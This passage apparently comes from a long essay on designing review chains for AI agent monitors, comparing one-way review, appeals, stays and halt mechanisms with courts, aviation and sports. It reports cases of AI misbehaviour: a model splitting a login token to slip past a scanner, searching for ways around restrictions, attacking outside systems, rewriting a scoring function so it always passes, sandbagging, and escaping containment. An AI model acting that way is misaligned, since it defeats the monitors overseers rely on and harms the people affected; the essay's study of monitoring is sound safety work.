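A company can forward every flag, wait for someone affected to appeal, pick cases at random, or refer the cases where the monitor's confidence was lowest. The table compares these methods, assuming as before that programmers contest half the wrong blocks and a tenth of the correct ones.

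| Cases sent to a reviewer | Number of cases | False alarms among them | Misses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 218 | 200 | 0 |
| Blocks that programmers contest | About 102 | 100 | 0 |
| A random sample of all commands | 218 | About 4 | 0.04 on average |
| The clearances the monitor doubted most | 218 | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to 2 |

Appeals find false alarms with the least review effort, because nearly every contested block in this example is wrong. Random sampling gives every command the same chance of review, but a monthly sample of 218 would include a miss only about once every two years. Sampling is therefore better for estimating how often a monitor errs, which is an auditor's job, than for catching individual errors. Referral by uncertainty could catch both misses or neither, depending on whether the monitor's confidence was low when it wrongly cleared those commands.

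Forwarding flags and hearing appeals against blocks are both one-way review, meaning review that reaches only one kind of verdict.

### Anthropic's quick pass and slow pass

Claude Code's monitor uses one-way review, because its slow pass checks only what its quick pass flags. In Anthropic's tests, adding the slow pass cut the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate on 52 real overstepping actions from 6.6 to 17 percent.

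Of 10,000 harmless actions, the quick pass flags 850, and the slow pass upholds 40 of those flags, or about 5 percent. Of 100 overstepping actions, the quick pass flags 93.4 on average, and the slow pass upholds 83. The slow pass therefore clears about 11 percent of the overstepping actions that the quick pass correctly flagged.

If 20 of 10,020 commands are dangerous, the slow pass clears 810 harmless commands that the quick pass flagged, along with about 2 dangerous ones. This makes the slow pass worth using unless one miss is as bad as about 390 false alarms. At a minute per retry, 390 false alarms waste six and a half hours, which is less than the week of work a colleague might lose if a branch is deleted. For permanent deletions, the company might therefore do better to block every command the quick pass flags, if users would tolerate the extra blocks.

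Even if the slow pass upheld every flag, the quick pass's own misses would keep the miss rate at 6.6 percent, and false alarms would rise back to 8.5 percent. The quick pass accounts for about two-fifths of all the misses (6.6 of 17 percentage points). To recover them, Anthropic would have to make the quick pass flag more commands or send some of the commands it clears to another layer. The split is rough because it is based on only 52 actions, of which the quick pass missed three or four and the slow pass five or six.

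Sending the clearances to the slow pass might not help much. Both passes read the same text and differ only in their final instruction, so the slow pass would probably repeat many of the quick pass's mistakes. The programmer has information that neither pass has, but Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers found that people who approve commands all day catch few of the dangerous ones. So a company should send people only a small, well-chosen share of the clearances.

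Some actions skip both passes, so the rules that exempt them matter as much as the monitor's accuracy. Users can set Claude Code to always allow certain commands, and some allow every shell command or Python script. When a user switches to the automatic mode, Anthropic suspends these blanket permissions, because otherwise the monitor would never see the commands that could do the most damage. Narrow permissions, such as running a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic admits that its list of permissions to suspend will always be incomplete.

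### Acquittals

American criminal law has one-way review by design. A convicted defendant can appeal, but the constitutional ban on trying a person twice for the same offence prevents the prosecution from appealing an acquittal, even one that rests on an obvious legal mistake. The usual justification is that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, and that without the ban the state could wear a defendant down with repeated trials.

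A company that reviews only its monitor's blocks has copied the law's asymmetry, treating blocks like convictions and clearances like acquittals. But the law considers a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal, whereas a wrongly cleared deletion usually does more harm than a wrongly blocked one. An agent also has no claim to be left in peace after a clearance. The legal justification therefore doesn't carry over, and the remaining reason to skip clearances is the work of reading thousands of them.

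Canada takes a middle course that a company could adopt more easily. Prosecutors there can appeal an acquittal on a question of law, but not because they think the trial court misjudged the evidence. An oversight chain could similarly let most individual clearances stand but review the principles behind them, such as whether permission to tidy a project covers branches on the team's server.

### Filters that test for something the harm requires

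One-way review is safer when the first filter looks for something the harm requires. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed another set of transcripts with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the missing set contained a fourth incident.

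Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, reduced them to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A model can't attack an outside company without reaching the internet, so this scan should miss fewer incidents than one that looks for suspicious behaviour. The search found no new incidents as severe as the four already known. It found those four again, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish a low miss rate.

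Claude's review may have been the weaker stage. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found they would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A reviewer reading the same reasoning could make the same mistake in any of the 9.2 million transcripts, however good the filter was.

### The sessions that OpenAI's monitor cleared

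In March 2026 OpenAI described an AI monitor that reads whole sessions of the coding agents its staff use, including the agents' reasoning. Out of tens of millions of sessions, it had sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, which would be one for every 20,000 sessions if there were 20 million. People could examine each alert closely, but they couldn't tell from the number of alerts how many harmful sessions the monitor had cleared.

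OpenAI's monitor had flagged everything that employees had reported independently. This is useful evidence about how much the monitor misses, because the employees didn't choose their cases from its flags, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many reports there were. If employees had reported 30 incidents and the monitor had caught them all, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 percent. Employees also report only what they notice, and they are least likely to notice the subtle misbehaviour that a monitor is also likely to miss.

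Less than 0.1 percent of the agents' traffic went unmonitored, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. But 0.1 percent of 20 million sessions is 20,000, which is twenty times the number of alerts.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later test that started from known failures. A model that could work alone for very long periods had kept looking for ways around its restrictions. OpenAI suspended internal access to it, built a new monitor, and replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines. The replays show that monitoring improved on failures somebody had already found, but not how well it works on failures nobody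 has noticed. A replayed model also doesn't always repeat what it did the first time.

A company also has to decide how much of a session each case should include. When a scanner blocked a command from the same model because it contained a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them as the program ran. A monitor that assesses one command at a time might clear every step, and then no reviewer would see the full sequence. OpenAI's new monitor therefore follows the entire session, and can pause it and alert the user.

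Delegation creates a similar problem in Claude Code, where an agent can hand part of its task to another agent. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the monitor check the instructions when the first agent delegates, while the monitor can still compare them with the user's request.

A flag can also fail to reach a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled the blocking and logging of dangerous requests on the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. Flagged traffic reached no reviewer, and the only way to find it later was to go back to the raw transcripts. To reviewers, a broken connection looks the same as a period with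 nothing to report. A company can tell the two apart by regularly sending a few test flags through the system and counting how many reach a person.

### What a 5 percent false-alarm rate means at scale

Reviewers could in principle have another AI system read everything the monitor cleared. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well such systems recognise misbehaviour in records of agents at work. Hall and Thompson call these systems auditors, but the systems would count as monitors in an oversight chain because they judge individual sessions.

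The records came from a METR collection in which people had labelled agents' misbehaviour by hand. The most important kinds were reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, reward hacked by rewriting the function that scored its work so that it always passed. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the strongest systems caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. The real detection rate for sandbagging may be lower, because most of those cases came from models that researchers had instructed to sabotage their tasks.

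A 5 percent false-alarm rate is manageable in a test set where misbehaviour is common. But suppose only 100 of 100,000 sessions involve sandbagging. The system flags 80 of them, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless sessions, so only one flag in 63 is real. A person spending ten minutes on each flag would need about 850 hours to check them all, and 20 cases would still go unflagged.

A second filter would make the workload manageable. If it performed like the slow pass in Claude Code, it would uphold about 235 of the false alarms and 71 of the real cases. Nearly one in four remaining flags would be real, and checking them would take about 51 hours. But undetected cases would rise from 20 to 29. One-way review is popular because it removes so much work, but no later layer checks the real cases it dismisses.

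Flagging 5 percent of OpenAI's 20 million sessions would produce a million alerts, a thousand times as many as the company reported. The rule that selects alerts for human review must therefore be far stricter than the setting for which Hall and Thompson give results. A system that catches 80 percent of sandbagging at a 5 percent false-alarm rate may catch much less at 0.005 percent.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI systems aren't yet suitable where a reviewer must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate works because known error rates can be subtracted out:

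**share of bad sessions = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

If the system flags 6.5 percent of sessions, the estimate is 1.5 ÷ 75, or 2 percent. But when misbehaviour is rare, the estimate depends heavily on knowing the exact false-alarm rate. With one bad session in 1,000, the system flags 5.075 percent of sessions. A company that believed the false-alarm rate was 4.9 percent instead of 5 would estimate more than twice the true number of bad sessions, and one that believed it was 5.1 percent would get a negative estimate. Hall and Thompson's recommendation therefore works better for common faults than for the rare, serious ones that most worry overseers.

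Two of the models tested, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the records at all, at least with METR's original instructions. A company that relies on such a system has to decide in advance how to treat a refusal. If its software treats anything other than a flag as a clearance, the sessions that a model refuses to label will never reach a person.

### Referral by doubt and referral by risk

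A monitor that passes on only the cases it is unsure about won't pass on those where it is confident and wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found little benefit in passing a cheap grading model's uncertain cases to a more expensive one. A monitor can instead choose cases by how much harm a mistake would do.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system for medical questions that uses both doubt and risk. Its AI agents sit in up to three tiers, modelled on how hospitals pass cases from nurses to physicians to specialists. Each agent rates the risk, states its confidence, gives its reasons, and recommends whether to send the case up. Either one agent's recommendation or a consensus of the tier triggers a referral. The tier above may refuse the case and return it with comments. If no agent in a tier recommends a referral, the case goes no higher.

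Letting any one agent refer a case catches more dangerous cases but also sends more harmless ones to the next layer. Suppose three agents each overlook 20 percent of dangerous cases and wrongly refer 5 percent of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, all three would overlook the same dangerous case only 0.8 percent of the time, but at least one would refer a harmless case 14.3 percent of the time. If the agents tended to overlook the same cases, the reduction in misses would be smaller. Allowing the next layer to decline referrals, as some high courts do with appeals, limits the extra work, but it may also decline a correct warning.

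Kim and colleagues report that their system beat the alternatives on four of five medical safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. But an escalation scheme depends on the lowest tier to refer cases upward. When Kim and colleagues added agents told to play down risk and resist referral, the system's safety scores fell, though they stayed above those of two rival systems.

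In another test, removing the bottom tier did the most damage, as one would expect from one-way review. But the bottom tier had three agents and the top tier only one, so the test partly compared losing three agents with losing one. The paper also defines lower scores on the test's benchmark as safer but presents higher ones as better. A separate comparison also supports the view that the bottom tier matters most. Putting the strongest models in the bottom tier and weaker ones above worked about as well as using the strongest models everywhere, and better than the reverse order. A company with one very capable model and a limited budget may therefore get more from using it as the first monitor than as the last.

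The system's agents often requested human help even when they were more than 90 percent confident, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. In a study with 20 triage scenarios, doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy from 40 to 60 percent. The sample is small, but it makes sense to refer cases based on risk as well as confidence, because a 5 percent chance of error matters more in a decision about an intensive care bed than in one about a routine appointment.

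Claude Code's monitor could use a similar rule. Since most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudged consent, the monitor could refer a command to the user whenever it detects a serious danger but infers that the user has consented. The rule would cover the branch deletion, and the programmer could answer "Did you mean the copies on the server?" in seconds. It wouldn't help with the quick pass's misses, since that pass gives no reasons, and Anthropic would have to measure how many needless questions the rule produced.

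### Appeals against content moderation

Social media platforms run the largest system of appeals against automated decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a decision about their posts or accounts, first through the platform's own complaints process and then before an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the internal process and platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

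People don't appeal at random, so we can't conclude that 30 percent of all moderation decisions are wrong. TikTok's figures show how far the error rate among appealed decisions can differ from the overall rate. The company claims that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Yet it reversed 46.2 percent of the complaints it decided in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tallies platforms' own reports. If both figures described the same decisions, users with a real grievance would have to complain about 35 times as often as users without one. That is possible, since most people whose posts broke the rules probably know it. But the accuracy figure also depends on how TikTok confirmed its decisions. If it treated every uncontested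 removal as correct, mistakes that nobody appealed would be counted as accurate decisions.

Reversal rates are an equally poor guide for comparing platforms. Maynard found that YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6 percent of complaints and the online retailer SHEIN in 93.5 percent. Maynard calls this rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate that the law provides, but a low rate could mean that a platform decides well, that its users complain about everything, or that it reviews complaints half-heartedly. YouTube also accounted for 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed for plainly unfounded complaints. Such penalties discourage frivolous appeals, but may also discourage valid ones from users who are unsure they are right.

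Very few cases go further. Maynard counted about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints decided, and 85.5 percent of the disputes that reached a decision went against the platform. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage or that platforms may be too lenient with themselves. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) points to another explanation. The centre, one of the independent dispute bodies, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72 percent of them, the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. The centre decided against platforms in 88 percent of all its decisions, but in 59 percent of those where it could see the content.

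An appeal therefore depends on the lower layer handing over the record. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but got enough material to review fewer than 150. It could review about two-thirds of its decided disputes over posts that a platform had left up, partly because it could open the user's link. An oversight chain should store the monitor's inputs and decisions where reviewers can reach them without relying on the monitor. Otherwise, its appeals will end in defaults too.

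Content moderation also lets people appeal a clearance, which most oversight chains don't allow. Users can challenge a platform's decision to leave up a post they reported. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63 percent of the decisions it reviewed to leave a post up, compared with 52 percent of removals. These cases aren't a random sample either, but they include about 1,300 posts that, in the centre's view, broke the platforms' own rules. If only users whose posts were removed could appeal, the centre would not have reviewed any of those 1,300 posts.

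The person harmed by a wrongly cleared command usually can't appeal because they don't know about it. Anyone who sees a harmful post can report it, but a colleague may not discover for weeks that an agent deleted their branch. The programmer using the agent does know, but has no reason to complain about getting what they asked for. Before an agent deletes a shared branch, a company could notify the last person who worked on it. That person knows whether the branch still matters and has a good reason to read the message, which would be sent even if the monitor noticed nothing wrong.

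## Decide who prevails while a disagreement is unresolved

Suppose the monitor blocks the deletion of the old branches, the programmer thinks the block is a mistake, and the security team needs until tomorrow to decide what the policy means. The standard of review determines who prevails tomorrow, but if the agent deletes the branches tonight, the security team's decision will come too late. An oversight chain therefore needs a rule for who prevails in the meantime, as well as one for the final decision.

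### Stays pending appeal

A court order can also take effect before anyone has finished reviewing it. Courts can grant a stay, which suspends the order until the appeal ends. Without a stay, an appeals court that takes the time it needs may decide too late to help the person who appealed, as Roberts (2009) explained for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Nken v. Holder*. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed the refusal to reopen his immigration case.

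The justices applied the traditional four-factor test for a stay. A court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that they are likely to win, whether they will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially harm others, and where the public interest lies. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the first two factors matter most, and a mere possibility of winning or of irreparable harm is not enough.

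The government wanted a stricter test that would have required Nken to show by clear and convincing evidence that his removal was unlawful. The justices objected that this would force a court to rush its decision on the appeal, when the purpose of a stay is to give it time to decide. For the same reason, a layer that wants to pause a deletion shouldn't have to prove first that the deletion is harmful.

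Before 1996, US courts could not hear an immigrant's appeal after the immigrant had left the country, so filing an appeal automatically suspended most removals. Congress then allowed appeals to continue from abroad and ended the automatic stay. In *Nken v. Holder*, the Supreme Court concluded that removal alone was no longer irreparable, since the government could bring back people who won. According to an encyclopedia entry on the case, the government admitted in 2012 that its brief had exaggerated how reliably it brought them back. A company that lets AI agents proceed with deletions because they are reversible should check this by restoring something from a backup. If an action can't be reversed, any serious challenge should pause it automatically, as an appeal did for most removals before 1996.

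Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result in *Nken*, regretted that nobody had given the Court figures on how often judges granted stays or how often the recipients later won. A company can easily collect both figures for its own pauses. It should also record the reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that the Supreme Court still uses the four factors but rarely explains its emergency rulings, so it is hard to tell how the justices apply them.

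### When a pause is worth its cost

The four factors can be turned into a rough calculation. Let I be the harm that nobody could undo if a dangerous action ran before the review ended, and D the cost of delaying a harmless one. If p is the probability of danger, letting the action run costs p × I on average and pausing it costs (1 − p) × D. Assuming the reviewer will recognise a dangerous action, the company should pause if

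**odds of danger > D ÷ I**

The threshold for a final block was the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. Pausing a harmless command usually does less harm than blocking it for good, because the command can still run later. A layer may therefore have enough evidence to pause a command but not enough to forbid it.

In the invented month, a flag raised the odds of danger to about 1 to 11. If a pause wastes five minutes, and deleting a shared branch without a backup destroys 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of work, the threshold is 1 to 480. The flagged command is far above that, and an average command that no layer has examined, at odds of 1 to 500, is only just below it. But if someone could restore the branch from a backup in 20 minutes, the threshold would be 1 to 4, and the company should let the flagged command run and review it afterwards.

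The same numbers can be used to calculate how long a pause should last. At odds of 1 to 11, pausing the unrecoverable deletion is worthwhile if it wastes less than about 218 minutes of work. If the reviewer would recognise only half of the dangerous commands, the limit falls to about 109 minutes. If the reviewer approves everything, pausing only wastes time.

Courts don't simply multiply the factors. Kennedy insisted that a strong showing on one of the first two cannot replace the other, whereas the formula lets a tiny chance of an enormous loss justify a pause. A company might also want to require a minimum probability of harm, because a monitor that finds some remote chance of disaster in every command would otherwise pause nearly all of them.

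### Any layer may stop, one layer may release

For irreversible actions, these consequences favour letting any layer stop the action but only one designated layer release it. The designated layer can correct a mistaken stop when it reviews the action, but no layer can undo a mistaken release.

Suppose three layers could each release a stopped command, and each would release 20 percent of the dangerous ones. If their errors were independent, at least one layer would release 49 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 20 percent if only a single designated layer could release them. With three layers, an agent or a hurried programmer could also try each one until one agreed.

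Letting every layer stop actions also blocks more harmless ones. If three layers each wrongly stopped 2 percent of 10,000 harmless commands, again independently, they would stop 588 between them, compared with 200 for one layer. At five minutes each, the extra 388 stops would waste about 32 hours. The additional layers are worth that time if they save a week of one colleague's work each month, but not if they only stop actions that a backup could reverse.

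The layer that releases an action should be best placed to settle the disagreement. The programmer can release a command if the dispute is about what they meant by "old", and the security team can if it is about what the policy forbids. The agent should never release its own commands. If the branches belong to a colleague, knowing what they meant isn't enough for the programmer to release the command.

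The rule can also apply to whole training runs. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's safety rules, objected that the rules treated decisions to proceed and to halt alike, so nobody below the leadership had a veto. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The burden of justification would then fall on those who want to continue the run instead of those who want to stop it.

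The asymmetric rule fails when stopping is itself harmful. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through converting the records in a database, the database may be left unusable, and Strom's hard stop delayed treatment that four patients needed. A monitor should examine such an operation as a whole before it starts, then interrupt it only at points where it can safely wait. Stopping also has to be hard to abuse, because if any alarming text can halt an agent, an attacker can stop work by planting some. Once the designated layer has released an action, the other layers should need new evidence to stop it again.

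### Fallbacks and permanent refusals

Claude Code roughly follows the asymmetric rule. Its monitor can stop a command and the user can usually release it by giving explicit permission.

The agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and these two limits detect different problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, and if errors were independent, the monitor would wrongly block three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million tries. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the monitor keeps misreading the same task. A person should look in either case. But false alarms alone would produce twenty blocks in about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session could reach the second limit even if every action was harmless.

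The return to manual approval breaks a deadlock by bringing in someone who can explain what they want. This doesn't require people to be better at spotting danger, and the tester study suggests that they usually aren't. If the agent is running with no user to ask, Anthropic has the software end the process. Stopping an overnight research agent may waste the rest of the night, but stopping one that keeps a hospital's booking system running could do more harm than the blocked command would have, so the company running it should have a person on call.

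The monitor's permanent ban on sending private code or passwords outside the company makes sense because nobody can reliably take back a secret once it is public. Organisations can add their own bans. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The monitor blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

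Requiring users to leave the automatic mode or run such a command themselves makes their responsibility clear, but it also removes the monitor when the risk is greatest. A company could require a second person to approve these commands before anyone runs them by hand.

### How quickly a halt takes effect

A layer's right to stop an action is of little use if the stop comes too late. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out an interim rule for the company's research. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The staff therefore have to justify letting the activity continue, whereas Nken had to justify a stay. Monitoring is expensive, adding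 by OpenAI's estimate roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model output it covers.

The rule still allows harm to accumulate. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an activity could continue for an hour before anyone has to stop it. In September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research run continued for about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert, because an automatic shutdown had failed.

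OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output ends no more than 35 seconds after a decision to halt its job. Output also stops if the central system goes down. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that the delay arises because the servers briefly store each job's permission to run, and that OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

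The halt acts on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on whether a researcher has written a stop function into a particular program. *Nken* draws a similar distinction between an injunction, which orders someone to do something or refrain from it, and a stay, which suspends the authority to act. Withdrawing an agent's permission to run is safer than telling it to stop, because withdrawal doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation.

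A thirty-five-second response can limit the damage from a training run that misbehaves for hours, but a command can delete a branch in under a second, so a monitor has to check such commands before they run.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same height over southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the two planes' automated collision-warning systems issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the cargo crew followed its warning system, so both planes descended. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

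The German accident investigators found that the rules on collision warnings were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made its procedures explicit. Pilots must follow the warning even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to a warning must not try to change the plane's path.

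A rule that any layer may stop the action would not have helped at Überlingen, because a plane can't pause in mid-air. When every course is risky, the interim rule has to specify which layer's instruction prevails. The planes would have missed each other if both crews had followed the warnings. They would probably also have missed if both had ignored them, since the Russian plane would have descended while the cargo plane stayed level. They collided because one crew followed the warnings and the other followed the controller.

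A fixed order can therefore matter more than picking the better layer each time. In an invented example, two planes can take instructions from either of two sources. If both crews follow the same source, one source keeps the planes apart 99 percent of the time and the other 95 percent. If each crew independently picks the better source 90 percent of the time, they follow different sources in 18 percent of encounters. If the planes fail to stay apart in half of those, the overall failure rate is about 10 percent. If both crews always followed the worse source, it would be only 5 percent.

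The same problem can arise with software agents. Suppose one agent has converted half of a database when the monitor tells it to reverse the changes, while the programmer tells a second agent to finish the conversion. Either instruction alone would leave a working database, but carrying out both might destroy it. The company should decide beforehand whose instruction prevails, even if it isn't sure which layer is usually right. When only one party acts on the verdict, as with a single deletion, a fixed order is less necessary and the reliability of each layer matters more.

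### Umpires and line calls

Sports have explicit rules for disagreements between officials and machines. In cricket, a batter can be out if the ball hits their leg and would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three posts behind them. The umpire decides, and either team may ask for a review, in which a tracking system predicts where the ball would have gone. If the system predicts the ball would have hit the stumps with less than half its width, the umpire's original decision stands, a rule known as "umpire's call". Two identical deliveries can therefore have opposite results, as two identical records can under clear-error review.

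The International Cricket Council kept the rule after a review in 2021. It reasoned that the system exists to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role, and that the machine's output is partly a prediction. Both grounds for deference that Horwitz distinguishes apply here, because the machine provides limited knowledge and the umpire has authority.

Tennis officials get no such margin. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge a line call, and the camera system's result was final even when the ball had missed the line by a millimetre. Many tournaments have since replaced line judges with the machine. The difference from cricket is partly justified, because the tennis system estimates where a ball landed, while the cricket system predicts where it would have gone. A monitor's finding that a command deletes files from a server resembles a line call. Its estimate of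 what the programmer would have wanted is more like cricket's prediction, and in a close case the programmer's own answer should stand.

An oversight chain that gives its monitor the last word should make it obvious when the monitor is off and specify who decides until it returns. At Wimbledon in 2025, operators accidentally switched off the automated line-calling system on part of a court without the umpire knowing. When a ball landed out, the system made no call, and the umpire had the point replayed.

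The possibility of being overruled can also change how people decide. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, compared umpires' calls before and after top tennis tournaments introduced machine review. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall after the change. They also called more balls in, so theyمless often mistook an in ball for out and more often mistook an out ball for in. Using a model of how umpires divide their attention, Almog and colleagues concluded that umpires cared more about avoiding wrong "out" calls once the machine could overrule them.

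A wrong "out" call is especially conspicuous because it interrupts a rally that should have continued, and wrongly stopping an agent is conspicuous in the same way. If another layer keeps overturning a reviewer's stops in front of colleagues, the reviewer may start letting doubtful commands through. A company that introduces machine review should therefore count false alarms and misses separately, because its reviewers could make fewer mistakes in total while more branches are lost.

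## Decide what auditors re-examine and on what terms

Auditors count an oversight chain's false alarms and misses, and the totals depend on what they treat as a mistake. Suppose the programmer released the blocked deletion and the branches turned out to hold a colleague's unfinished work. One auditor would count the release as a mistake, while another would consider it a reasonable decision that ended badly. Auditors usually come last in the chain, so if they defer too readily to the people and programs they examine, mistakes may go unnoticed.

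In the most demanding kind of audit, the auditor decides a sample of cases again from scratch. For the deletion, the auditor would read the request, the policy and whatever remains of the branches, then decide whether the command should have run. If the sample is random, this measures how often the chain reaches the wrong result.

Checking procedure is quicker. The auditor checks whether the programmer opened the branches before releasing the command, had authority to release it and wrote down a reason. But a reviewer can follow every step and still be wrong, sometimes because of the steps. Suppose the company lets reviewers lift a block only for clear error, and a programmer with mild doubts leaves a mistaken block in place. The verdict was wrong, but the programmer followed the company's rule. An auditor who checks only the verdict will blame the programmer, and one who checks only the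 procedure will record the block as correct. An auditor who checks both can find that the company's standard kept the mistake in place.

An auditor can also plant errors and see which layer catches them. Planted errors can test the auditors as well.

### Two accuracy rates from one sample

Suppose reviewers make 1,000 decisions and get 100 wrong. An auditor who decides every case again catches 80 of the wrong decisions and mistakenly disagrees with 45 of the 900 right ones. A second auditor reads the same cases but counts an error only when firmly convinced of it, and so flags 25 of the wrong decisions and 9 of the right ones.

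| | Auditor redecides afresh | Auditor counts only clear errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded | 125 | 34 |
| Reported accuracy (true figure 90%) | 87.5% | 96.6% |
| Reported accuracy if wrong decisions double (true figure 80%) | 80.0% | 94.2% |

The deferential auditor reports accuracy 9 points higher for the same work. More seriously, when the reviewers' error rate doubles, that auditor's figure drops by only 2.4 points, which a manager could easily mistake for noise.

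A company that disciplines reviewers over audit findings should still have auditors count only clear errors, because about a quarter of the deferential auditor's criticisms are unfair, compared with more than a third of the other auditor's. To estimate how well the chain works, the company should use fresh review.

The company can calculate the true error rate from either auditor's count if it knows how often that auditor catches wrong decisions and objects to right ones. Hall and Thompson's work suggests the same correction for AI systems that flag misbehaviour. The auditor who redecides cases recorded errors in 12.5 percent of them, catches 80 percent of wrong decisions and objects to 5 percent of right ones, which gives (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 10 percent. The deferential auditor's figures give (3.4 − 1) ÷ (25 − 1), also 10 percent. But the second estimate is more sensitive to mistakes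 in these rates. If the company underestimates each auditor's rate of objections to right decisions by half a percentage point, the first estimate rises to 10.6 percent and the second to 11.8 percent.

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

A US veteran who disagrees with a decision about disability benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and then to an independent court. For years, a team of staff attorneys at the Board checked a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions. When the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge suggesting a correction. The checks were meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

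Drafts were selected for checking at random, so checked and unchecked drafts should otherwise have been alike, and comparing them measures the effect of the checks. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. The comparison can't rule out that the prospect of a check made judges more careful with every draft, since that would have improved both groups equally.

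But the team missed many errors. The Board published accuracy rates of 91 to 95 percent for more than a decade, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). Two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, write in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the team found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions the team had passed, the court reversed them or sent them back about three-quarters of the time.

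The last figure is less damning than it looks, because veterans choose which cases to appeal. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated in *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) that veterans took about 10 percent of the Board's decisions to court around 1999 and 2000. The court ruled on the merits of about 1,800 cases a year and faulted the Board in 67 percent of them, or roughly 1,200. That is 3 percent of the 35,700 decisions the Board issued annually. A high failure rate in court is therefore compatible with 94 percent accuracy overall, if veterans appeal most of the bad decisions. The comparison in which the court and the team disagreed about the same decisions is much stronger evidence.

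They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what an error is. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) told Congress on behalf of the GAO that the Board's reviewers had to respect the judges' discretion and look only for "undebatable" errors. Most of the review team, as well as its chief, had to agree on an error before they told the judge. The court could also fault the Board for not explaining a decision properly, and about three-quarters of its reasons for sending cases back were of that kind. The Board reported 91.9 percent accuracy for cases under its newer appeals process in the 2022 financial year, while the court sent back, wholly or partly, more than 80 percent of the cases that reached it from 2019 to 2022.

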